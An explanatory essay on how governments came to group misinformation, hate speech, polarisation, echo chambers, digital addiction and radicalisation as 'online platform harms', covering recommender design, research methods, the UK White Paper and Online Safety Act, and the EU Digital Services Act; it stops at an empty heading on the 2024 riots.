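# Online platform harms as a policy category: misinformation, hate speech, polarisation, echo chambers, digital addiction and radicalisation

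## Platforms, feeds and the six named harms

Since about 2019, governments have used policy categories such as "online platform harms" to group varied worries about social media, including misinformation, hate speech, polarisation, echo chambers, digital addiction and radicalisation. A platform here is an online service, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X, that shows its users' posts to the public. Nearly 5 billion people use such services (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*). Most platforms earn their money from advertisers.

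### How a feed works

A feed is the list of posts that a user scrolls through. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three designs in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Under a subscription design, people see posts from the accounts they follow. A network design adds resharing, so a post can reach people who don't follow its author. Under an algorithmic design, software picks the posts it predicts the user will respond to, and whom the user follows hardly matters. TikTok's For You page comes close to this. Platforms mix the designs, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic one.

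Software called a recommender system selects and orders the posts. It works in steps because it could not score every post for every user in the time a page takes to load. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, and the system sorts them by that estimate. Further rules adjust the order, for instance to keep one prolific poster from filling the screen.

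Engagement here means activity the platform can measure, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Companies weigh these differently. Facebook has combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube predicts how long someone will watch. It ranked videos by clicks until 2012 and changed its method after clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

The predictions rest mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Predictions about any single post are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan thinks these systems are powerful in the aggregate, because they are good at finding posts that will appeal to very large audiences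 and at matching niche material to the few people who want it.

Companies also use engagement as a proxy for income. A company cannot trace how one post in a user's feed affects next year's revenue, but it can see whether the user tapped on it, and people who keep tapping tend to come back and see more ads. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which intercepted X's feed in people's browsers, found that five posts in every batch of 35 were ads.

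### Moderation and curation

A platform can limit a post because it breaks a rule, or simply because the platform would rather show people something else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls enforcing rules "moderation" and distributing attention more generally "curation". He distinguishes them by the reason for the action. Hiding a post because its author broke the policy on threats is moderation, while hiding an equally unwelcome post that breaks no rule is curation, even if both authors see the same drop in readers.

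Lazar notes that the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie draws the line differently, counting any such reduction in visibility as moderation. European law roughly matches Lazar's distinction. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, ties content moderation to illegal material and breaches of a service's terms. It defines recommender systems separately, and broadly enough to include the ordering of search results.

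In practice, moderation and ranking overlap. Platforms estimate, for example, the probability that a post is hate speech and use that score in ranking, so a suspect post stays up but ranks lower. Small adjustments like this can have large effects. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a 10% cut in the chance that a user notices a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold.

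### Illegal or lawful, personal or societal, harm or risk

Illegal content breaks a law, as a death threat does in most countries. Content is lawful but harmful if it is legal but people think it injures users or society, such as a stream of videos that glamorise extreme thinness. The boundary between the two varies by country, most of all for hate speech. The opening recitals of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* list "illegal content, online disinformation or other societal risks" as separate items, and mention risks to individual users alongside risks to "society as a whole".

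Harm to individuals is easier to document than harm to society. A person who loses savings to a fraudulent advert can describe what happened, but no individual can give a similar account of a fall in a country's trust in its elections. The research agency Revealing Reality faced this problem when it interviewed 55 adults for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Most of them said that something online had harmed them, but the agency acknowledges in *How people are harmed online* that participants cannot easily report societal harm, and that someone misled by disinformation may never find out.

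The interviews tested an Ofcom model that distinguishes three things people tend to conflate. A hazard is a message, image or video that could cause harm. Harm is the bad consequence for a person. Risk factors, such as poor mental health or a platform's popularity counters, change the chance that the hazard leads to harm. Many people encounter a hazard without being harmed. The worst harm in the interviews seemed to come from cumulative exposure, although participants found single shocking incidents much easier to recognise. This finding is tentative because it relies on participants' own accounts of what had hurt them and why, but it gives some reason to doubt a policy of judging posts one at a time.

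EU law addresses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to society. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must look for such risks in their design, their functioning and the way people use them. Because a risk is something that may happen, a company can have a duty to deal with it before anyone has proved that it caused harm.

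### What the six names refer to

The six harms are different kinds of thing, and a researcher would look for each in a different place.

| Name | Meaning | Kind of thing | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; disinformation if someone spreads it to deceive | Content | A post |
| Hate speech | Expression that urges hatred, discrimination or violence against people for a trait such as race or religion | Content | A post |
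| Echo chamber | A setting in which people meet mostly views like their own | Pattern of exposure | Everything a person saw |
| Polarisation | A division of the public into camps that move apart in opinion or, in its affective form, dislike and distrust each other | State of a population | Surveys of many people |
| Digital addiction | Use that a person cannot control and that damages their life | Condition of a person | One person's habits and distress |
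| Radicalisation | A person's movement towards extreme views and, in some cases, towards violence | Process | One person over time |

Usage is looser than the table suggests. The Integrity Institute's *All Harms*, a catalogue of 47 entries, includes both ransomware and confirmation bias, which is a habit of mind. It lists extremism as a type of content and excessive use as something platforms encourage. It has no entry for polarisation.

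An invented case shows how the names for these harms overlap. Martin lives in a town where a hostel for asylum seekers has just opened. He watches a video about it to the end, and over the following weeks his feed fills with increasingly angry videos about migrants.

One clip invents a crime, which makes it misinformation, and disinformation if the uploader knew the story was false. Another calls migrants vermin and tells viewers to burn them out, which is hate speech and illegal in many countries. Most of the others are accurate reports of real offences, or sour but lawful opinion, and a moderator would have no reason to act on them. But if Martin sees two hundred such clips and almost nothing else on the subject, he is in an echo chamber created by the clips together rather than by any one of them.

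Martin also watches clips until two in the morning, has tried to stop, and is in trouble at work for lateness. That may be addiction, whatever the clips are about. He starts to loathe everyone who votes for the party that supports the hostel. His loathing is part of polarisation only if thousands of people on both sides feel the same way. In the spring he joins a private group, comes to think that violence is justified, and offers to help plan an attack on the building. An investigator looking back would call the whole sequence radicalisation.

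A single chain of events can therefore be an example of all six harms, so adding up the cases under each heading counts parts of it several times. The harms can also occur separately. Martin could have reached the private group after seeing only true stories, and most people who watch too many videos never join such a group.

### Three ways to study the effects

Did the recommender do this to Martin, or did he do it to himself? Researchers have three main ways of approaching that question.

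In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts through American servers. Each account searched for its assigned topic and watched at least 25 matching videos, then scrolled the For You page for up to an hour a day, for 9 or 15 days, while a language model decided which videos to watch and like. Some accounts started with only a divisive topic but also watched any cooking videos that came up. Across eight accounts per topic, TikTok recommended 5,117 videos on US politics, 735 on the flat earth, 126 on vaccines and 6 on climate change. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds for every topic except politics.

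Researchers can run audits like this without the company's help. The audits show what a platform serves to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how the videos affect viewers. The results also depend heavily on how the accounts behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not receive a noticeably political feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that test accounts usually differ in both who they pretend to be and what they do, so it is hard to tell which the platform responded to.

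Biased recommendations are weak evidence of a recommender's influence unless researchers know what the person would have watched without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with bots that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people for 60 videos. One bot then kept watching what the person had watched, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. The study covers YouTube in 2021 and 2022, after the company had overhauled its system, so it cannot rule out that the earlier version led people to more partisan videos.

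Observational studies track people's behaviour without intervening. Panels that record browsing can follow thousands of users for months, though they capture what people clicked on but not what the platform offered them. Other studies use chance differences in timing. For example, Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so economists could compare students' mental health at colleges with and without it. Such studies can cover whole populations and long periods, but they rely on an assumption, in this case that nothing else relevant differed between the early and late colleges.

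Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds can separate a feed's effects from differences between the people who choose it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Switching it off for people who were used to it had no measurable effect on those views, and neither switch affected affective polarisation. The effects probably differed because people followed conservative activists the algorithm had shown them and kept following them after it was switched off. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before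 the experiment and may have differed in other ways.

This complicates a well-known earlier result. Academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election and detected no change in their political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such tests to asking long-time language learners to stop practising for a week and concluding, when they remain fluent, that the lessons never worked.

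### What an experiment on individuals can miss

Random assignment has a further problem on a social network because the participants and everyone else keep talking to each other. Someone switched to a chronological feed still sees what friends reshare, and the friends found much of it through the algorithm. In a nationwide American experiment on Facebook, a message that let people share that they had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the recipients' friends. A simple comparison of people who did and did not get the message would have found only the 60,000.

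A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, models users who post more when their friends post more. Suppose a new feature makes each user write *d* extra posts, and that each user also writes *b* extra posts for every extra post that their friends write on average. If everyone gets the feature, the total increase per user, *x*, must satisfy

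*x* = *d* + *bx*, and so *x* = *d* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose an experimenter now gives the feature to a random half of users. Both halves have the same mix of friends, so both get the same indirect boost, which cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one half's average from the other's, leaving only *d*. The test therefore measures a share 1 − *b* of the true effect, which is half if *b* is 0.5 and a tenth if *b* is 0.9. Treating more people or running the test for longer does not help. The shortfall is bigger where a few users have enormous followings, even if the response to each friend is the same.

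The model is about how much people post, and nobody has measured *b* for hatred or distrust. If users react against what their friends do, the individual test may overstate the collective effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such tests will usually underestimate it on social media. That seems reasonable, but it only makes a null result from individuals weak evidence of safety, not evidence of a large hidden harm.

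The remedy is to assign whole groups of connected people to the same condition. Platforms have long done this when they test their own products, and researchers have done it with communities on Reddit. The guide *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) acknowledges that outsiders who alter feeds through a browser extension cannot do this. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes working on open platforms instead, where researchers can modify parts of the service while participants stay among their real contacts. Group designs are expensive and less precise, because a trial that randomises 200 towns has only 200 units to compare, however many people live in them.

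## How separate concerns became one category

Before 2019, governments had policies on most of these harms, but different officials ran them and each policy had its own remedy. The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*, which proposed a new law in April 2019, listed many of these harms together.

### Five separate tracks

Child protection has the longest history. It dealt mainly with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, so the debate was about how to find and delete them. In Britain the Internet Watch Foundation, an independent body, sent take-down notices to hosting companies. In 2018 American technology companies sent 18.4 million reports of such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Australia created an eSafety Commissioner in 2015 to help bullied children, and by 2019 the commissioner also handled illegal content and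 the sharing of intimate images.

Police and interior ministries dealt with terrorist content. From 2010 a unit of London's Metropolitan Police told platforms which posts it thought illegal and asked them to apply their own terms of service. Kretschmer, Furgał and Schlesinger could find no explicit legal basis for this arrangement (*The Emergence of Platform Regulation in the UK*, 2022). After the Westminster attack of March 2017, British ministers called in Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. In June the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which promotes software that detects and removes propaganda. Speed was the priority because, according to the government, a third of all links to Islamic State propaganda were shared within an hour of upload.

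The European Commission first tackled online hate speech with a voluntary code, which it agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. The companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. Germany went further in 2017 with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). Platforms with more than two million German users had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts, such as Holocaust denial, within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days, or risk a fine of up to €50 million. The act relied on offences already in the German criminal code.

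Worry about "fake news" followed the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016. It grew in 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had exploited Facebook users' data. British ministers were mainly concerned about hostile states. They counted more than 40 different stories that Russian state media and covert accounts had spread after the Salisbury poisoning. Also in 2018, the European Commission worked with Facebook, Google and Twitter on a code of practice, in which the companies promised to make political advertising more transparent and to curb automated accounts.

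Doctors and children's charities dealt with screen time. Britain's chief medical officers commissioned a review of the research, which found associations with anxiety and depression but no evidence that screens caused them. They advised parents to keep phones out of the bedroom at night and have some meals without screens. The charity 5Rights put more of the blame on companies in a 2018 report on "persuasive design" features such as notifications and friend counts.

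Echo chambers and polarisation had no comparable policy of their own.

### How the tracks merged

Some of these concerns had begun to merge before the White Paper. The UK Council for Child Internet Safety dropped the word "Child" from its name and took on hate crime, extremism and violence against women. The Green Paper of October 2017, which was part of an earlier consultation, still relied on voluntary cooperation, but the government later acknowledged that only a fairly small group of the larger companies took part. Of those who responded to that consultation, 60% had witnessed harmful or inappropriate behaviour online, and only 41% thought that companies took their reports seriously. Ministers cited these figures as evidence that voluntary measures had failed, although people who answer a consultation on internet safety are unlikely to be typical users.

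A series of scandals then brought several of these concerns together. In *Content Not Available*, the legal scholars Leiser and Harbinja (2019) describe a general feeling after Cambridge Analytica that "something must be done". In February 2019 a House of Commons committee called for action on disinformation, and Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm after the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl. In March a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. Ministers mentioned the attack in the third paragraph of their foreword to the White Paper, which appeared three weeks later.

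They also complained that the existing rules were a patchwork. A programme made by the broadcaster ITV had to meet the full Broadcasting Code when it went out live and a shorter set of rules on a catch-up service, but no regulator's rules applied to it on a video-sharing site.

The ministers called their plan "the first attempt globally to address a comprehensive spectrum of online harms". The claim was fair as to breadth, since the German law covered criminal speech and each European code dealt with a single problem. Australia's commissioner was the nearest precedent but had a much shorter list of harms to deal with. But the White Paper had no legal force, and Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019), in *The Online Harms White Paper*, a response for the Carnegie UK Trust, thought the government had left so many questions open that its paper read more like another Green Paper.

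### What the list contained

The UK government defined online harms as content or activity that harms individual users, particularly children, or that threatens the British "way of life" by undermining national security, trust or shared rights. It then listed 23 harms in three columns.

| Column | Entries | Which of the six harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with a clear definition | Child sexual abuse; terrorism; hate crime; harassment and stalking; incitement to violence; encouraging suicide; extreme pornography; revenge pornography; sexting by under-18s; modern slavery; organised immigration crime; illegal sales, such as drugs and weapons; uploads from prison | Hate speech, where it is a crime; radicalisation, where the material is terrorist |
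| Harms with a less clear definition | Disinformation; extremism; cyberbullying and trolling; intimidation; coercive behaviour; violent content; advocacy of self-harm; promotion of female genital mutilation | Disinformation; radicalisation, where the material is extremist |
| Underage exposure to legal content | Pornography; other inappropriate material, including social media for under-13s, dating apps for under-18s and excessive screen time | Digital addiction, in part |

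The columns sort harms by how clearly they are defined and by the user's age, so a company learns little from them about how each harm arises. They also separate harms that belong together. Terrorist material is in the first column and extremist material in the second, although both raise the worry that people will be radicalised. Hate crime is in the first column, but ministers' description of a future code of practice also included hateful posts that might be legal but still hurt someone.

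The White Paper's table lists deliberate falsehood but has no entry for honest mistakes. Elsewhere in the document, however, the government warned that inaccurate posts about vaccines endanger public health whatever the motive.

Excessive screen time was officially in scope, as an example in brackets, but the government did not expect the regulator to set requirements on it because there was too little evidence. The government put designed addiction, meaning features such as infinite scroll that keep people using a product, in a separate box labelled "emerging challenge" rather than in the table. There it admitted that nobody had reliably counted the people affected, and that some experts would call their behaviour compulsive rather than addictive. It promised more research and left open the possibility of rules later.

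The government mentioned echo chambers only as an aid to disinformation. It reasoned that someone who sees only one type of content will miss the rebuttals to a false story and overestimate how many people believe it, and it proposed that platforms promote a wider range of news. Polarisation had no entry either. The government came closest to addressing it when it warned that disinformation could "fracture community cohesion".

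The table covered misinformation, hate speech and radicalisation, which an official could point to in a post. Echo chambers, which describe a pattern of exposure, and polarisation, which describes the state of a population, appeared only in the surrounding text, and addiction was somewhere in between.

Ministers made one proposal about the feed itself, which was that companies should ensure their algorithms did not favour extreme and unreliable material to keep users engaged. They put it in the section on disinformation, although it could also have affected radicalisation and hate speech.

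### What the government left out

The government excluded harms for which it thought an effective response already existed. The largest group was harm to organisations, which included most competition matters, most copyright infringement and many cases of fraud. It also excluded harm to individuals that resulted directly from hacking or a breach of data protection law, and anything that happened on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software.

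Other reviews covered market power. A panel under the economist Jason Furman had reported in March 2019 that digital markets had too little competition. The panel wanted a new unit to enforce a code of conduct on the largest companies, and the government promised to reply later in the year.

Responsibility for advertising was split among several bodies. The competition authority was considering a study of digital advertising, the data protection regulator was examining how advertisers use personal data, and the culture department planned its own review of advertising rules. Yet the government wrote in the White Paper that advertising rewards companies for collecting data about users and for holding their attention, since people who stay longer see more adverts. This short, clear account of why advertising matters comes three pages before the table of harms but had no influence on it.

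### Too broad or too narrow?

Leiser and Harbinja thought the list far too broad. They compared the first two columns with existing criminal law and found that all 13 harms with a clear definition were already offences. The legal status of the second column was much less certain. Spreading fake news was not an offence as such, advocating self-harm did not appear to be criminal, and "violent content" could include films and video games. They objected to grouping such dissimilar things in an "overarching bundle", and objected even more to the government's statement that the list was neither exhaustive nor fixed. They argued that a regulator could add almost anything to it in the right political climate.

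They also distrusted the evidence, much of which came from surveys and campaigning charities. Ofcom's research had found that 59% of adults thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks. That figure is weak evidence about the harms, since an activity can benefit most people and still endanger some. Their objection to the government's claims about knife crime is stronger. Ministers called gang content on social media a contributing factor and cited rising crime figures, but nobody can tell from those figures whether the content caused any of the rise.

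The comparison with criminal law supports only part of their case. A law against stalking punishes the stalker but does not oblige a platform to provide a working complaints system, which is the sort of thing the White Paper was meant to achieve. The first column was therefore not redundant merely because it listed crimes. The criticism does hold for the second column. Companies facing large fines would have had to guess what "trolling" meant, and it would have been safer for them to delete more.

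Woods and Perrin had proposed a legal duty of care for platforms before the government adopted the idea. With Walsh, they welcomed the White Paper but argued that the government relied too heavily on its list of harms. It planned codes of practice for 11 types of content, so a company would have to decide which type a post belonged to before it knew which code to follow. They also saw little use in separating harms with clear definitions from those with less clear ones, since even a well-defined harm has borderline cases. They pointed out that an employer who sees a floorboard sticking up repairs it without first working out whether somebody will break a leg or twist an ankle.

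Woods and colleagues also found the list too narrow. They called the exclusion of economic harm a mistake because online fraud and scams were Britain's biggest category of property crime. They thought the government had failed to explain what it meant by harm to society, and gave disinformation as their example.

### The government's replies

The consultation closed in July 2019 with more than 2,400 responses. The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper: Initial consultation response* (2020) came out the following February and made its main concession on free speech. Companies would have to remove illegal content quickly but would not be forced to remove particular legal posts. They would decide what legal material to allow, say so in their terms and enforce those terms consistently, with stronger protection for children. The government also said regulation would concentrate on companies'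 systems, which partly gave Woods and colleagues what they had asked for. *Online Harms Deconstructed* (2020), a commentary from the technology-law society SCL, called the response "half-finished" and criticised unexplained changes from the White Paper's wording.

In December, the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper: Full government response to the consultation* (2020) replaced the three columns with a general definition of harm and a limited number of priority categories, to be set out in secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act). Companies' duties would depend on whether material was illegal, harmful to children, or legal but harmful to adults. Only a small group of large, high-risk services would have to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults.

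This arrangement was clearer and answered part of the complaint about an open-ended list. It also moved the emphasis towards individuals. Companies would have to understand the risk of harm "to individuals on their services", a test that suits bullying better than polarisation. Ministers still promised to tackle misinformation about vaccines, which they presented as a danger to users. In *The UK government's full response to the Online Harms White Paper* (2020), the campaign group Global Partners Digital still saw serious risks to free expression and privacy. No bill had yet reached Parliament, and the law that eventually followed had a different scope again.

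### Online harms and competition part ways

The White Paper was one of many official documents on platforms at the time. Kretschmer, Furgał and Schlesinger read eight of them, published between September 2018 and February 2020, and hand-coded every problem the documents presented as needing a remedy. They found more than 80 distinct harms.

| Report | Date | What it mainly treated as harm |
|---|---|---|
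| Ofcom on harmful content | September 2018 | Illegal content, misleading political adverts, fake news, risks to children |
| Cairncross Review of journalism | February 2019 | Newspapers' loss of advertising income, and its contribution to disinformation |
| Commons committee on "fake news" | February 2019 | Influence on elections, distorted opinions, mental health problems |
| Lords committee on internet regulation | March 2019 | Illegal, harmful and antisocial content |
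| Furman review of competition | March 2019 | Abuse of market power, users' lack of control over their data |
| Online Harms White Paper | April 2019 | Harm to individuals and society |
| Competition authority on digital advertising | December 2019 | Excessive data collection, restrictions on rival services |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on targeting | February 2020 | Child abuse, disinformation, polarisation, biased recommendations |

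The number 80 depends on which reports the researchers chose and how finely they divided the problems, so it is best read as a sign of how far the vocabulary had spread. The differences between the reports are more informative. Ofcom and the White Paper covered harm to people and left the economy aside, while Furman's panel and the competition authority started from market power. The Cairncross Review connected the two, arguing that platforms took the advertising money that had paid for reporting and that disinformation filled some of the gap. Polarisation was missing from the White Paper's table, but by 2020 it was on an official list of harms.

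Both groups of reports covered mostly the same companies. Of 4,325 mentions of firms, 76% were of Google, Facebook or their subsidiaries. This is partly due to the choice of documents, since the competition authority's report was about search and display advertising, which those two companies dominated. Even so, no firm headquartered in Britain appeared.

In *The emergence of platform regulation in the UK* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Kretschmer, Furgał and Schlesinger described the unease about lawful but undesirable behaviour as a "moral panic". They argued that attention to the growing list of harms had crowded out practical questions, such as how a regulator would monitor a platform and what would trigger it to intervene. "Moral panic" seems too strong for a list that also included child abuse and terrorism, but Woods and colleagues had made the same point about practical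 questions in 2019.

Different regulators took on the concerns that the reports had separated. In December 2020 the government confirmed Ofcom as the regulator for online harms. It had also announced a Digital Markets Unit inside the competition authority to deal with the market power of the largest companies. Data protection stayed with the Information Commissioner's Office. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that three bodies with such different legal principles may produce inconsistent rules, particularly for recommender systems, whose effects fall within all three remits. The regulators had seen this problem themselves, and in July 2020 they formed what became the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to negotiate the issues that the government had not settled in law.

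## What current laws include and leave out

The European Union and Britain have the two broadest laws on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest services to look for damage to society, whatever kind of content causes it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to look for particular crimes and for material that harms children. Polarisation and echo chambers are not crimes, so the British law leaves them out, but the European law can cover them.

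### The EU's four areas of risk

Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2022, very large platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks at least once a year. They must do so again before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 34(1) divides the risks into four areas:

- the spread of illegal content;
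- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

None of the six harms appears in this list by name. Three of them (illegal hate speech, disinformation, and the behavioural addictions that an interface may encourage) appear in the recitals, which guide courts but create no duties.

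Under Article 34(2), companies must also examine how the risks are affected by their recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms of service and their enforcement, advert selection, and use of data. They must take account of deliberate manipulation, for instance by networks of fake accounts, and of differences between regions and languages. A company whose moderation works well in English but badly in Slovak therefore has to treat that gap as a source of risk.

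Once a company has found a risk, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it, such as changing the interface, adjusting the recommender system or limiting certain adverts. The company chooses the measures and must consider their effect on free expression. If it fails in these duties, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, against X in December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, so it did not test Articles 34 and 35.

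### Where the six harms fit

The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, publishes an annual account of the risks that companies and outside groups have reported. The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 23 platforms and two search engines and gives a good idea of how each harm is categorised in practice.

Hate speech falls under illegal content if it breaks the law. The Board mainly follows a 2008 EU decision that covers hate speech based on race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin. Several companies use wider definitions in their own rules, and they report hatred of women or gay people partly under gender-based violence or discrimination.

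The Board divides false information among several categories. It puts invented election dates under civic discourse, fake cures under public health, and old footage of bombings presented as new under public security. A code of conduct on disinformation, which succeeded the voluntary code of 2018, has been part of the Act's framework since July 2025, but companies can still decline to sign it.

On radicalisation, the Board describes terrorist groups that use platforms to win over and recruit followers, including minors. It extends this concern to violent groups that no government has listed as terrorist. Someone who drifts towards extreme but lawful views is harder to classify.

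Compulsive use comes under the protection of minors and under well-being. The Board accepts that engagement ranking may lead to "addiction-like behaviour" even when none of the content is harmful. A law based on types of content could not address this. The idea has spread beyond social media, and the fashion retailers Shein and Zalando both told regulators that parts of their design could be addictive.

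Polarisation and echo chambers have no heading of their own. The nearest area is civic discourse, but the Board warns that this is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes public debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that citizens have to tolerate lawful opinions they find controversial. The Board also notes that recommender systems may reduce exposure to a range of sources. Article 38 requires very large services to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user, so people can leave a personalised feed whether or not it amounts to an echo chamber. A regulator who wanted to act against polarisation would have to argue that a platform's design damages civic discourse, without treating political disagreement itself as damage.

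### What makes a risk "systemic"

The word "systemic" comes from financial regulation. A bank poses a systemic risk because its collapse can bring down other banks that have lent to it. Amazon relied on this meaning when it challenged the Commission's April 2023 decision to designate its online shop as a very large platform. Amazon argued that online marketplaces do not form a system because they do not depend on one another, so trouble cannot spread between them and they cannot create systemic risks.

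The General Court of the European Union rejected the argument on 19 November 2025 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025). The judges held that the Act addresses risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. One company acting alone can create such a risk. The largest platforms differ from smaller ones in the scale and impact of the risks they create.

Amazon also said that adverts and reviews in a shop mostly concern products and have little to do with elections or public health. The judges noted that Amazon forbids political campaigning and religious advocacy in its adverts, and took this as a sign that users could try to post such things. They asked only whether lawmakers had made a manifest error in thinking that big marketplaces might create some of the listed risks, which is an easy test for a law to pass. They did not find that Amazon had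 harmed an election. Amazon intends to appeal, according to European Newsroom.

Under the ruling, a regulator need not show that any of the six harms spreads from one platform to another. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, concludes that connections between services now matter only if they add to a risk's scale and impact. They often will, since false stories and recruiters move between sites. A commentator for EU Law Analysis (2026) accepts that the judgment limits the comparison with banking, but argues that the two regimes still share a method. Regulators in both fields ask for assessments in advance, put heavier duties on the most important firms, and act under uncertainty because the possible damage is large.

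Article 34(1) requires a risk assessment to "include" the four areas, but the court did not settle whether companies must also look for risks outside them. Palumbo thinks the judgment points towards a closed list, because the judges mention only the listed risks and never suggest that there could be others. This is thin evidence, because Amazon's case depended on whether shops could cause any of the listed risks, so the judges had no reason to discuss further ones. The question matters for polarisation in particular, because a closed list would cover it only as an effect on civic discourse.

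### What the regulators have reported so far

The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025, the day before the judgment. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) summarises the report as covering sexual material involving children, terrorist content, violence against women, foreign interference in elections, and abuse that drives people out of public discussion. Marketplaces added counterfeit goods, financial scams and unregulated medicines. Both companies and campaign groups worried that recommender systems might promote harmful posts to increase engagement. The Board also repeatedly insisted that the Act protects free speech, which Scott reads as an answer to American accusations of censorship.

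Under Article 35(2), the Board must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) argues that the Board's first report did neither. The Board arranged the risks in the order of Article 34, without saying which were most common or how they differed between countries. Readers could not trace most claims to a source. The Board also listed measures against the risks without judging whether any of them worked.

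Comparing the companies would have been difficult anyway, because they measure risk differently. Watolla found that Facebook rates hate speech at level four of five before its safeguards and level two after them. Pinterest rates illegal content as a whole as a medium risk before its controls and a low risk after them, and Google uses no scale. Facebook and Pinterest each set their own scale and rate the effect of their own safeguards.

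Watolla seems mistaken in accusing the Board of covering only risks that have already turned into harm, because in the sentence she quotes, the Board declines to give an overview of such risks. Most of her other points still apply to the second report. The Board again names no best practices, saying it is too early. It adds a useful warning that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, and that the existence of screen-time tools does not show that they work.

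### Britain: crimes and children

In November 2022 the British government dropped its plan to make the largest services deal with lawful material that harms adults, after critics argued that companies would delete legal speech as a precaution. The Online Safety Act still provides for the largest services to offer adults tools for filtering out some lawful content, including abuse based on traits such as race, and to enforce their own terms consistently. It gives children more protection, requiring services to shield them from lawful material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and from bullying and hateful content.

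The definition of harm narrows the law further. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee notes in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that "harm" means physical or psychological harm. Like the government's 2020 test, this definition concerns harm to individuals, so it leaves out polarisation.

Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) is a register that companies can use to look up where and how each illegal harm occurs. It groups more than 130 priority offences into 17 kinds of harm, with a chapter on each kind and six more chapters on other offences. The chapters on terrorism, hate, foreign interference and false communications cover parts of radicalisation, hate speech and disinformation. There is no chapter on polarisation, echo chambers or addiction.

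The register treats design as something that can make a crime more likely. Ofcom singles out encryption, anonymity, livestreaming and recommender systems. It explains that a recommender may show more and more hate speech to a user who engages with it. Ofcom can therefore ask a company about its ranking, but only in connection with an offence or with harm to children. When companies assess the risks to children, they must also consider features that affect how long children stay on the service, such as autoplay. They have no such duty towards adults who cannot stop watching harmless videos.

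This gives companies more certainty than the EU's broad headings, because Parliament and the courts have already defined most of the offences. But companies still have to sort content by type first, which Woods and colleagues objected to in the White Paper. In the hypothetical case of Martin, a British platform would have to deal with the clip telling viewers to burn migrants out. It might also have to deal with the invented crime story, if the uploader knew it was false and meant to cause harm. It would have no duty to examine why Martin had seen two hundred lawful clips on the same subject. A very large platform in the EU would have to do so if feeds like his were common enough to affect civic discourse or public security.

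### The riots of 2024

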